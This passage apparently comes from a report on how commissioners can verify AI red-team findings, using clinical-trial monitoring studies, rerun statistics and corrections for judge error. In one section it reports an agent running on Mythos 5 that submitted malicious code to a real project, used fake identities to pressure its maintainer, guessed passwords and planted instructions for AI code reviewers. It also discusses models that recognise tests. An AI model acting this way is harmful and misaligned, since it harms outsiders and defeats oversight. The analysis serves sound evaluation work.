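The studies so far mostly tested whether corrections changed a trial's result. ADAMON, a German-led experiment, tested whether serious mistakes get through more often when monitoring is lighter. In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to full or risk-adapted monitoring. They randomised whole sites because a monitor who corrects one patient's paperwork usually retrains the staff, which affects the other patients too.

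Full monitoring included complete source data verification for every patient. Lighter monitoring varied with the trial's risk and, in intermediate-risk trials, with whether the monitor had noticed problems at the site.

| | Intermediate-risk trial, site with problems | Intermediate-risk trial, site without problems | Low-risk trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's existence and consent | All patients | All patients | All patients recruited by the visit |
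| Other key data | At least 50% of patients | At least 20% of patients | At least 20% of patients recruited by the visit |
| All remaining data | One patient | One patient | None |
| Usual visits | At least three a year | At least one a year | One in total |

Near or after the end of each trial, independent auditors who did not know how each site had been monitored examined the records of 1,618 patients. They found at least one major violation of the rules on consent, eligibility, treatment, outcome measurement or reporting of serious adverse events in 64.2 percent of patients at fully monitored sites and 59.2 percent at the others. After adjustment for differences between trials and sites, the shares were nearly the same under the two strategies. The confidence interval was consistent with full monitoring reducing the share of patients with violations by at most 8.2 percentage points. Full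 monitoring took 2.7 times as many hours on site.

This is the best evidence for checking less, but the lighter strategy left many individual errors undiscovered. Monitors at fully checked sites documented problems in 465 patients, compared with 287 at the lightly checked ones, because they looked at more patients. The rate per monitored patient was almost the same (62 and 64 percent), so the sample gave a fair picture of the whole. Brosteanu and colleagues accept that extensive monitoring may tell a sponsor more about what went wrong, but they value it less because it did not reduce the number of violations. A commissioner reading a finished report, however, can no longer prevent the evaluator's mistakes and checks only to learn what went wrong.

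Lighter monitoring also did worse at getting serious adverse events reported. Among the events that sites had reported late or not at all, 31 percent (50 of 162) were still unreported at lightly monitored sites, compared with 18 percent (23 of 128) at fully monitored ones. These counts are fairly small, and this was not the study's main outcome.

A French experiment, OPTIMON, was less favourable to lighter monitoring. Klatte describes it in a doctoral thesis that includes the text of a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. OPTIMON randomised 83 sites in 22 studies and analysed 759 participants. Major problems remained for 40 percent of participants under risk-based monitoring and 34 percent under full monitoring. The adjusted difference was 8 percent in favour of full monitoring, but it could have been as large as 22 percent. The researchers had decided beforehand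 to tolerate no more than 11 percent, so OPTIMON could not show that lighter monitoring was as good.

Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* combines the two experiments. The risk of a remaining major problem was 1.03 times as high under risk-based monitoring, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.33. The reviewers have moderate certainty that risk-based monitoring is not inferior, but the interval still includes a risk one-third higher. A sponsor might accept that to save half its monitoring budget, while a commissioner worried about a dangerous capability might not.

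An HIV trial called START went further and tested dropping routine visits. All 196 sites had central monitoring and checked their own records, and a random selection also received an annual visit. Major problems were found for 6.4 percent of participants at visited sites and 3.8 percent at the others, probably because the visits exposed problems that went unnoticed elsewhere. Cochrane reports that none of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's validity, and that the visits cost an extra $2 million. With 4,371 participants split about equally, that would be roughly $36,000 for each additional participant with a known major problem.

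### Do warning signs point to the right places?

Targeted checking saves money only if the targets are well chosen. In a study that Klatte describes, a statistical scoring system picked 12 sites of an international trial for a visit, and local coordinators picked nine low-scoring sites that they thought might have problems. Monitors found major problems at 11 of the system's 12 sites and two of the coordinators' nine. The system was better at identifying sites with major problems, but the study covered only 21 sites.

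Stenning and colleagues ran a stricter test, TEMPER, in three British cancer trials. The trial teams chose sites to visit by counting warning signs, such as missing forms, unanswered queries and departures from the protocol. For each flagged site, the researchers visited a similar site with few or no warning signs. Monitors found a new major or critical problem at 88 percent of the 42 flagged sites and 81 percent of the 42 comparison sites. Chance could easily explain the difference.

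Many of the problems concerned patients who should have signed a new consent form after an update to the safety information. When those are excluded, 86 percent of flagged sites and 60 percent of unflagged sites had major problems, so the warning signs had some predictive value. But a sponsor that visited only flagged sites would still have missed major problems at more than half of the unflagged sites. Two popular warning signs, fast recruitment and poor return of forms, had no clear predictive value. Slow answers to queries, departures from the protocol and the trial team's general unease about a site had modest value.

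Commissioners are likely to use warning signs too, such as odd formatting or an implausible success rate, to choose which findings to rerun. TEMPER is a reason to test those signs before relying on them. Commissioners can do this by also checking some findings that look normal and comparing the results.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Most of the reassuring results above depend on averaging. A trial is designed to answer one main question, fixed in advance, by comparing groups of patients, so a wrong date of death for one patient in 533 hardly affects the result if such errors are random. A red-team report is usually a list of separate claims, so an error in one of them doesn't average out. The finding that verification did not change the conclusion therefore supports checking red-team results less only when the conclusion is something like a success rate over thousands of prompts.

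The low error rates don't apply to red-team findings either. The 1.1 percent in the TransCelerate analysis and the 0.36 percent in I-SPY COVID are rates of corrected data fields, many of them simple copying errors, rather than rates of false claims. When ADAMON's auditors looked at how sites had conducted the trials, they found major violations for 62 percent of patients. An evaluator who exports transcripts automatically may make almost no copying errors and still misjudge a tenth of the outputs.

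It would also be a mistake to use ADAMON's 20 percent as the share of findings to check, because the experiment compared a package of measures with full monitoring and never tested 20 percent against 10 or 40. Audited sites had about ten audited patients each, so a 20 percent sample would be two patients. Checking two would reveal that staff were using an outdated consent form for everyone, but a random check of two would miss an error in a single patient's data 80 percent of the time. Similarly, a small sample of red-team findings is good at exposing a faulty test environment that affected every finding but bad at locating a single misjudged answer.

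Brosteanu and colleagues excluded high-risk trials from ADAMON because their risk-adapted plan for such trials was only slightly lighter than full monitoring. ADAMON therefore provides no evidence that light checking is enough for the most serious findings.

Central statistical checks need plenty of comparable data. A report of 40 handwritten attacks from one evaluator is like a single small trial site with no others to compare it with. With several thousand scored outputs from a dozen testers, the commissioner could compare testers as statisticians compare hospitals, and might find that one succeeds three times as often as the others on the same task. That would be a reason to look more closely at that tester's results, but the comparison couldn't show whether the cause was skill, a lenient judge or invented results.

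Trials normally have a medical record that exists whether or not the patient joins the study. The only record of a red-team attack may be the transcript that the evaluator saved, and comparing the report with that transcript would only check one of the evaluator's records against another. Server logs held by the developer are more like the death registry, because the evaluator doesn't control them. If the testing left no logs, the commissioner can usually run the prompt again, whereas a trial monitor can't repeat a patient's heart attack.

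### What a commissioner can still use

The most transferable practice is to check a few essential things for every item and the rest for a sample. ADAMON's monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, even at the best sites. A commissioner with a report of 60 findings could confirm for all 60 that the input and output are complete, the model version is correct and the exchange appears in the logs. The commissioner can automate much of this. Reruns and expert judgement cost more, so the commissioner would reserve them for the most serious findings and a random sample of the others.

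The commissioner should choose the essential fields before the report arrives, as trial sponsors do before the first patient enrols. But it usually has to read the whole list of findings before deciding which matter most, because red-teamers are often hired to discover failures that nobody expected.

Where a finding rests on judgement, the cancer trial's experience favours blind re-scoring over a more careful comparison of documents.

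The plan should also state in advance what will trigger heavier checking. The Japanese sponsor could trust most of its familiar sites partly because it was ready to return one of them to full verification. For example, a commissioner might decide that a single missing log entry means checking the logs for every finding by the same tester. Without such a rule, the commissioner may be tempted to explain the missing entry away, especially if the release date is close.

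Some of the money saved on checking should go towards preventing errors at the start of the work. Brosteanu and colleagues concluded that source data verification could neither prevent nor correct most of the violations they found, and they partly blamed complicated and ambiguous trial protocols. In I-SPY COVID, the error rate fell from 0.37 percent to 0.29 percent after sites introduced automatic data transfer, although other improvements over the same period may have contributed. Similarly, a commissioner's contract can require that the test software automatically save the full record of every attempt, and that the commissioner and evaluator agree on the scoring rule before testing begins.

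## How many reruns does an intermittent failure need?

A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, whereas a medical record shows the same date each time a trial monitor opens it. How many reruns a finding needs depends on how often the failure appears, which a report can easily overstate.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score. The serving software divides the scores by the temperature setting, converts the results into probabilities, and draws a token at random, so each token's probability is proportional to exp(score/temperature). Suppose an answer can begin with either a refusal or compliance, and the refusal's score is higher by 2. The model complies about 12 percent of the time at temperature 1 and about 1.8 percent at 0.5. At 0, the software always takes the top-scoring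 token, so the model should refuse every time.

Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the results of additions, so a total depends slightly on the order of the numbers, which can change with whatever else the server is processing. These small differences can decide between two nearly tied tokens, and a different token can change the rest of the answer. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful requests to small open models five times each at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73 percent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 18 percent.

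Other causes change the per-run failure rate itself. A provider may update the model without changing its name, or adjust a filter in front of it. An agent that searches the web may find different pages a week later, and its tools may have new versions. Extra reruns average out random variation between runs, but if the model has been updated, they measure only the updated model's failure rate.

The commissioner should therefore first restore the model version, tools and environment, and use the evaluator's temperature. Setting the temperature to 0 for a cleaner answer would hide the 12 percent failure in the example above. The commissioner should also use a new random seed (the number that starts the random draws) for each rerun, because a repeated seed may reproduce the same output.

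### From a per-run rate to a number of reruns

If the per-run rate is r, one rerun misses the failure with probability 1 − r, and m independent reruns all miss it with probability (1 − r)^m. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, that product has to be 5 percent or less:

(1 − r)^m ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

If a failure occurs in half of all runs, the chance of missing it is 6.25 percent with four reruns and about 3 percent with five.

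| Per-run rate | Reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure | Average number if the commissioner stops at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 2% | 149 | 48 |
| 1% | 299 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 950 |

If a failure occurs at a low rate, the number of reruns needed is close to 3 divided by that rate. This is the same calculation that gave 59 checks for a very long report with 5 percent invalid findings, applied to runs instead of findings.

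A commissioner that only wants to know whether the failure can happen can stop rerunning at the first failure. To estimate how often it happens, the commissioner should fix the number of reruns in advance and complete them all, because stopping at the first failure overstates the rate on average.

The commissioner seldom knows r beforehand, but it can decide the lowest failure rate that would still hold back the release. If that rate is 1 percent, it should plan for 299 reruns. If the failure appears in none of them, the commissioner can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that the failure never happens.

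Rerunning a one-line prompt 299 times costs very little. At the $500 assumed earlier for a long agent run, 299 reruns would cost $149,500, and checking the developer's server logs is a far cheaper way to confirm that the original exchange took place.

In a long list of findings, some true ones will fail to reappear even with enough reruns of each. Suppose 60 findings are all true, each failure appears in 10 percent of runs, and the commissioner reruns each one up to 29 times. On average, about three will not reappear in those reruns. Rerunning those three up to 29 more times each would take fewer than 90 runs and would usually reproduce all of them.

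### When clean reruns count against a claim

The chatbot disclosed a customer's address in 3 of the evaluator's 20 attempts. If the true rate were exactly 15 percent, the chance of 19 clean reruns in a row would be less than 5 percent. But 20 attempts is a small sample, and the true rate may be lower.

A fairer comparison allows for chance on both sides. Suppose the evaluator saw k failures in n attempts, the commissioner saw none in m reruns, and both were sampling the same behaviour. Any k of the n + m runs were then equally likely to be the ones that failed. The chance that all k fell among the evaluator's runs is

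C(n, k) / C(n + m, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test. For 3 in 20 and 19 clean reruns, the result is 12.5 percent, which is too high to accuse anyone. It takes 33 clean reruns to bring it below 5 percent.

| Evaluator's record | Clean reruns needed if the evaluator's rate is exact | Clean reruns needed if the evaluator's rate is uncertain |
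|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 of 20 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 of 20 | 19 | 33 |
| 2 of 20 | 29 | 68 |
| 1 of 20 | 59 | 380 |

The two methods nearly agree for frequent failures. Rerunning is a poor way to challenge a failure seen once in n attempts, because the commissioner needs 19 × n clean reruns.

The same method works when some reruns fail. If the commissioner sees the disclosure once in 20 reruns, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least that large about 30 percent of the time, so the two records are compatible.

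A result below 5 percent shows that the two sets of runs probably differ, but not why. The commissioner should rule out possible causes such as a changed filter or the wrong temperature before suspecting that the red team made up the finding. Clean reruns can contradict a claim that the failure happens about 15 percent of the time, but not a claim that it happened once.

### Twenty honest findings that won't come back

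All of this assumes that the evaluator counted its attempts fairly. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 different prompts once each, and each has a 2 percent chance of making the model fail. About 20 will produce a failure, and the evaluator reports those 20 with genuine transcripts. Each reported prompt will still make the model fail in only 2 percent of reruns, because only luck distinguishes it from the other 980.

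If the commissioner reruns each finding once, there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 20 recurs. With ten reruns each, about four will recur at least once. The test above is valid only if nobody chose the runs because of their results. A commissioner that knew only that the evaluator had 20 failures in 20 reported runs might apply it to those and its own 20 clean reruns. It would get a probability of about one in 138 billion, which would look like overwhelming proof of fraud even though the evaluator had done nothing dishonest.

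The evaluator's result does reproduce for the set as a whole. If the commissioner ran all 1,000 prompts again, it would again get about 20 failures, nearly all on prompts other than the original 20. The accurate finding is that the model fails on about 2 percent of requests of this kind. By the rerun formula, 149 attempts would give an attacker a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Patching the 20 reported prompts would leave the model about as vulnerable as before.

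A very different mix of failure rates could produce a list that looks the same. If 990 of the prompts fail 1 percent of the time and the other ten fail 90 percent of the time, trying each prompt once again gives about 19 findings. About nine are dependable attacks and ten are accidents. Rerunning each finding three times would separate them almost perfectly, since a dependable attack has a 99.9 percent chance of recurring at least once, compared with about 3 percent for an accident.

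To prevent this misreading, the evaluator has to record the attempts on each reported prompt, the prompts it discarded, and its rule for stopping. A tester who repeats a prompt until it works and reports "1 of 12" has a less informative record than one who decided on 12 attempts in advance. The same applies to a tester who rewords a prompt 50 times and submits the version that worked.

The best remedy is for the evaluator, after choosing a prompt, to run it again a fixed number of times and report these confirmation runs separately from the run that found the failure. In the example, 20 confirmation runs for each of the 20 findings would take 400 runs, fewer than half as many as the original search. About 13 of the findings would show no failure at all, so the commissioner would learn how rarely the failures on its list recur.

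### How often does a single run mislead?

Larsen's study sent 876 harmful requests to four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds, giving 70,080 answers in all. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label across the 20 answers, although some of this variation came from the judge rather than the model.

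For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen then compared a single answer's label with the majority label of all 20 answers, and the two agreed 92.5 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1 percent with three answers and 97.8 percent with ten. Among only the five answers at one temperature, a single answer's label matched the majority 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

The 92.5 percent figure measures agreement with the majority result, not the chance that one rerun will settle a finding. If Llama refuses a request 17 times and answers it three times, a single refusal agrees with the majority even though the failure is real and appears in 15 percent of runs. Most of the requests were also easy cases, since Llama refused 83 percent of the time overall. Red-team findings come from the minority of prompts that produced a failure. Within every model, prompts with more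 compliance were less stable, so single reruns of those prompts would probably disagree with the majority more often.

Stability also varied with the subject of the request. Of 112 requests related to copyright, 89 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. A keyword search assigned these categories afterwards, so they are rough, but the results suggest that using the same number of reruns for every kind of finding would waste effort on some and miss others.

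Larsen calculated how many attempts an attacker would need on average before the model complied, using the 454 request-model pairs with at least one compliant answer. The median was two attempts. This figure also has a selection effect, because 20 answers will often miss a failure that occurs 1 or 2 percent of the time, and the median then excludes those slow cases.

All four models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the study used plain requests without jailbreaks. Its figures may not hold for agents or for the much larger models that most commissioners pay to have tested.

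### The incident of July 2026

Some agent failures can't be rerun as they happened. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running seven models on a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. One of the agents, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

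The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agent didn't break out of anything. Some of the task instructions also mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with those instructions. UK AISI says the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond the exercise in some runs where the task was solvable as written.

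The institute reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Red Sky Alliance reports that the institute cautioned against treating 19 as a rate. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so dividing 19 by 122 would be meaningless. The share of runs with unsanctioned actions is a better measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent.

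If the 43 runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. An early failure could therefore make later ones more likely, which violates the independence assumption behind every formula above.

The attack on the maintainer happened in one run. If its rate were 1 in 43, whoever commissioned such a test would need 128 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again, and more than 800 reruns without an attack before those counted as evidence against the original finding. Nobody could responsibly do that many reruns on the live internet, where real maintainers could be targeted.

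### Rebuilding the scenario

The institute built a replica instead. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, software replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made such a summary of the original run up to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second AI model with no internet access generated a fake response to each command, using the original transcript as a guide, so no action reached the outside world.

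They also added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times in all. Across ten models, 42 percent of runs continued the attack, counting preparation as continuing. Mythos 5 continued in every run even with all 16 clarifications, although when asked separately, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. When the summary also had a section ordering it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A check with five runs would have missed that failure more than half the time.

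In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 100 new scenarios with the same kind of temptation and ran each several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of these runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Among newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none of 300. By the formula, the upper limit for Opus 5.5 is about 1 percent if the 300 runs were independent. Because they were three runs of each of the 100 scenarios, 3 percent is a safer limit.

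| Setting | What counted as a recurrence | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original exercise | Any unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 9 of 43 runs |
| Replica with all 16 clarifications | Continuing or preparing the attack | 25 of 25 |
| Same, with an order not to attack | Continuing or preparing the attack | 3 of 25 |
| 100 new scenarios | Trying to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% |

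These percentages measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. The replica starts when the agent has already chosen its target and prepared the attack, so 25 out of 25 shows that Mythos 5 persisted once it got that far. It doesn't measure how often an agent gets that far from a fresh start. XenoSpectrum reports that models attacked less if they recognised the harm early but almost never stopped after beginning. Anyone who reruns an agent's failure therefore has to state where in the transcript the rerun began.

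### Where the two investigations agree

The institute and Anthropic both published their analyses on 23 October. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, and newer models much less so. Anthropic had already blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task for this behavior in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues also describe motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly treated facts that fit a real person equally well, such as a file in the project for an AI coding assistant, as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported continuing.

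Anthropic also examined the eight other Mythos 5 runs. According to XenoSpectrum, the model repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password in six of them and tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers in five. Anthropic called the main case "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

Two investigations are less reassuring than two separate sets of runs would be, because both teams analysed the same original transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues also say they worked closely with Anthropic and discussed findings with it. The teams' agreement is therefore good evidence about what the agent did, but weaker evidence about why it did it.

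Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. The institute won't rule out that newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2 percent of the new scenarios, while newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. When newer models declined to attack, they mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This favours Anthropic's explanation a little, but a model that had recognised the test might produce the same reasoning.

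### What a replica cannot settle

Recognising an artificial environment can distort a model's results in either direction. The model may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are fictional, or hold back if it suspects a test of its conduct. In 89 percent of the new scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and the institute left it out of the main analysis of the replica for a similar reason. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9 percent of a set of replica runs, so its results are easier to interpret.

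A commissioner should give more weight to a failure that recurs in a replica than to one that doesn't. The institute recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 made that claim when a real person was involved. Before dismissing a failure that doesn't recur, the commissioner should search the model's reasoning for signs that it noticed the test.

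It is also still uncertain what Mythos 5 thought was real in July. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it to investigate the maintainer inside the replica, it concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated. But a simulator did generate every response about the maintainer there, and the researchers concede that it's unclear what a reasonable model should have concluded. They also had no access to Anthropic's training records, so their theory that training rewarded convenient conclusions rests on indirect evidence.

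The institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, so it is unlikely to repeat the original conditions. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for another review, which can check both teams' interpretations of the July runs but can't add more runs.

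## What if the check itself is wrong?

After a rerun, someone still has to decide whether the new output is a failure. A wrong decision may lead the commissioner to confirm an invalid finding or fail to confirm a true one. Two probabilities describe the check's accuracy: s is the chance that an invalid finding fails its check, and r is the chance that a true finding does. The 51-of-200 plan assumes a perfect check, with s = 1 and r = 0.

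### A flawless report that nearly always fails

Suppose all 200 findings in a report are true, but each has a 10 percent chance of failing its check. If the commissioner checks 51 and rejects the report if any fail, the probability that the report passes is 0.9^51, or about 0.5 percent. The commissioner would therefore reject a report with no false findings 99.5 percent of the time. Even if the chance of a failed check were only 1 percent, the commissioner would reject it 40 percent of the time. Chattinnawat (2013), in *Investigating design of zero acceptance number single sampling plans with inspection errors*, found the same weakness in industrial plans that allow no defects, where a 1 percent inspection error sharply reduced the chance of acceptance.

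The opposite mistake, passing an invalid finding, attracts less attention. If valid findings always pass but only 80 percent of invalid ones fail, the chance of accepting a report with ten invalid findings doubles, from 4.9 to 9.8 percent. A lenient checker can also look efficient. Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, calculated that missed defects reduce the total amount of inspection because fewer batches go on to a full review.

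Allowing more failures in the sample is of limited help. With s at 0.80 and r at 0.10, checking all 200 findings would produce about 20 failures if every finding is true and about 27 if ten are invalid. To keep the risk of accepting a report with ten invalid findings below 5 percent, the commissioner could allow at most 19 failures. A report with no invalid findings would exceed that limit more than half the time.

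Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they try to show that a disease has disappeared from a region. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, Handali and Pawitan (2012) worked with an antibody test for tapeworm infection that wrongly flags 4 percent of uninfected people. If officials test 500 people, they need fewer than 15 positives to be 99 percent confident that under 1 percent of the population is infected. A region with no infection would meet that limit only 15 percent of the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require testing about 5,000 people.

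Handali and Pawitan suggest giving a more accurate test to people who test positive, and a commissioner can likewise recheck findings that fail. Suppose a specialist panel rejects 95 percent of invalid findings and 2 percent of true ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If a finding counts as invalid only when it fails both checks, r falls from 10 percent to 0.2 percent, while s falls from 80 to 76 percent. The commissioner can then check 65 of the 200 findings and accept the report only if none fails both checks. A report with ten invalid findings passes just under 5 percent of the time, and a flawless one passes 88 percent of the time. For a flawless report, the panel would have to examine only six or seven findings.

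### Correcting the failure count

A commissioner that wants to estimate the share of invalid findings, p, can correct for the errors of its check. Invalid findings fail with probability s and true ones with probability r, so the share of checks that fail, f, is on average

f = p × s + (1 − p) × r

Solving for p gives

p = (f − r) / (s − r)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores from an AI judge.

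Suppose the commissioner checks 80 findings from a long report and 16 of them (20 percent) fail. If s is 0.80 and r is 0.10, the estimate of p is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14 percent. That means about 11 findings in the sample are invalid, of which nine failed and two passed. The other seven failures are true findings. A finding that failed its check has only a 57 percent chance of being invalid, so the commissioner shouldn't discard it on that basis alone.

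The estimate depends heavily on r, the rate at which true findings wrongly fail the check. If r were 5 percent, the same 16 failures would imply that 20 percent of findings are invalid. If r were 15 percent, the estimate would be 8 percent, and if r were 20 percent, wrongly failed true findings would explain all 16 failures. Changing s, the rate at which invalid findings fail the check, has less effect here. The estimate would be 17 percent if s were 70 percent and 12.5 percent if s were 90 percent.

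Even if the commissioner knew s and r exactly, a sample of 80 would leave a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 27 percent. If the commissioner instead estimated s and r from 50 findings known to be invalid and 50 known to be true, the interval would run from 0 to 31 percent. Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty in r, because most of the findings are true. Lee and colleagues advise starting with a small pilot and then adding test cases of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In this example, about 80 of the 100 test cases should be true findings.

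To decide whether to accept the report, the commissioner can convert the invalid rate it will tolerate into a limit on failed checks. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at r + (s − r) × the tolerable rate, then lowers it to allow for chance and for uncertainty about s and r. With a tolerable rate of 20 percent, the limit starts at 24 percent of checks and drops to 11 failures in 80 after the allowance. The report had 16 failures, so the commissioner could not accept it, even though the best estimate of its invalid rate is 14 percent.

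The correction also needs a reasonably good check. The margin of error is divided by s − r, so it is three and a half times as wide when the difference is 0.2 as when it is 0.7. Feng and colleagues show that when an AI judge falls below a certain quality, a large sample it has scored is less useful than the small human-labelled set used to test it. In that case, the commissioner should rely on the human labels.

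### Testing the checker

To measure s and r, the commissioner can mix cases with known answers into the batch without telling the checkers which they are. The true cases can be failures it has already confirmed in its own product. It can make invalid cases by altering genuine findings, for example by replacing working instructions with ones an engineer knows will do nothing. If the check involves reruns, the true cases should be about as intermittent as the real findings and get the same number of reruns, because r includes the chance that a true failure doesn't reappear.

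In July, Apollo Research (2026) tested AI judges by planting failures, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions, in records of coding sessions. The judges graded the severity of 2,904 records. Some judges were consistently harsher than others, so a fixed severity threshold would select different cases depending on the judge.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the full correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The researchers used those error rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs and calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the error rates. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the error rates are the same for all the pairs.

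A commissioner should measure s and r on known cases drawn from the model and the kinds of attack in the report. Lee and colleagues show that values measured on one model can be reused for others if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the mistakes can also depend on which model wrote the answer. On biology questions, one judge's s − r was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Reusing error rates in this subject led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) raises the same problem with red-teaming studies, which rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model under attack.

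### How accurate are automated judges?

The choice of judge can determine almost the entire result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight classes of attack on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests per model. For a class of translation-based attacks, keyword matching, which checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, counted 144 of 150 cases as successes (96.0 percent). A stricter AI judge, which also considered how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 4 (2.7 percent), moving the class from first of the eight to last.

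The stricter judge was probably closer to the truth in this case. Of the 50 responses the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English. But they had no independent human labels, and neither judge was consistently stricter across the study. A third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes in another class of attack where the stricter judge found 56.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four automated judges against 6,642 human labels, using outputs from four models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, many of the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right about 45 percent of the time on one model's answers to unmodified requests and 58 percent on another's.

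The researchers had labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the test left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The results therefore understate average accuracy, but they fit the commissioner's situation, because a red-team report also contains only outputs that some judge has called failures. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged outputs, or 22 percent, harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs). That share should be higher for a list of handwritten attacks, because some of the attacks in the test generated thousands of outputs per request, which gave the flagging judge many chances to make a mistake.

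The same HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88.3 percent of the time in a comparison from September. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six evaluation methods on two sets of labelled outputs. The first had 400 outputs, including refusals, labelled by the majority vote of three people. The second had 330, with no refusals. JADES, which divides a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both. It wrongly counted 5.8 percent of failed attacks as successes on the first set and 3.9 percent on the second. JADES's developers also created the first set, which may have favoured it, but it did equally well on the second.

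Easy cases can hide most of a judge's mistakes. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 outputs to eight judges. All eight rejected 918 of the outputs and accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that a human labeller considered successful. The table converts results from these two studies into s and r. For Mu's second set, the counts follow from the published percentages.

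| Judge | Outputs | True successes rejected (r) | Failed attacks rejected (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Mu, second set | 6 of 73 (8%) | 247 of 257 (96%) |
| JailbreakBench, one overall verdict | Mu, second set | 18 of 73 (25%) | 227 of 257 (88%) |
| Keyword matching | Wan and colleagues | 7 of 48 (15%) | 965 of 992 (97%) |
| HarmBench classifier | Wan and colleagues | 21 of 48 (44%) | 986 of 992 (99%) |

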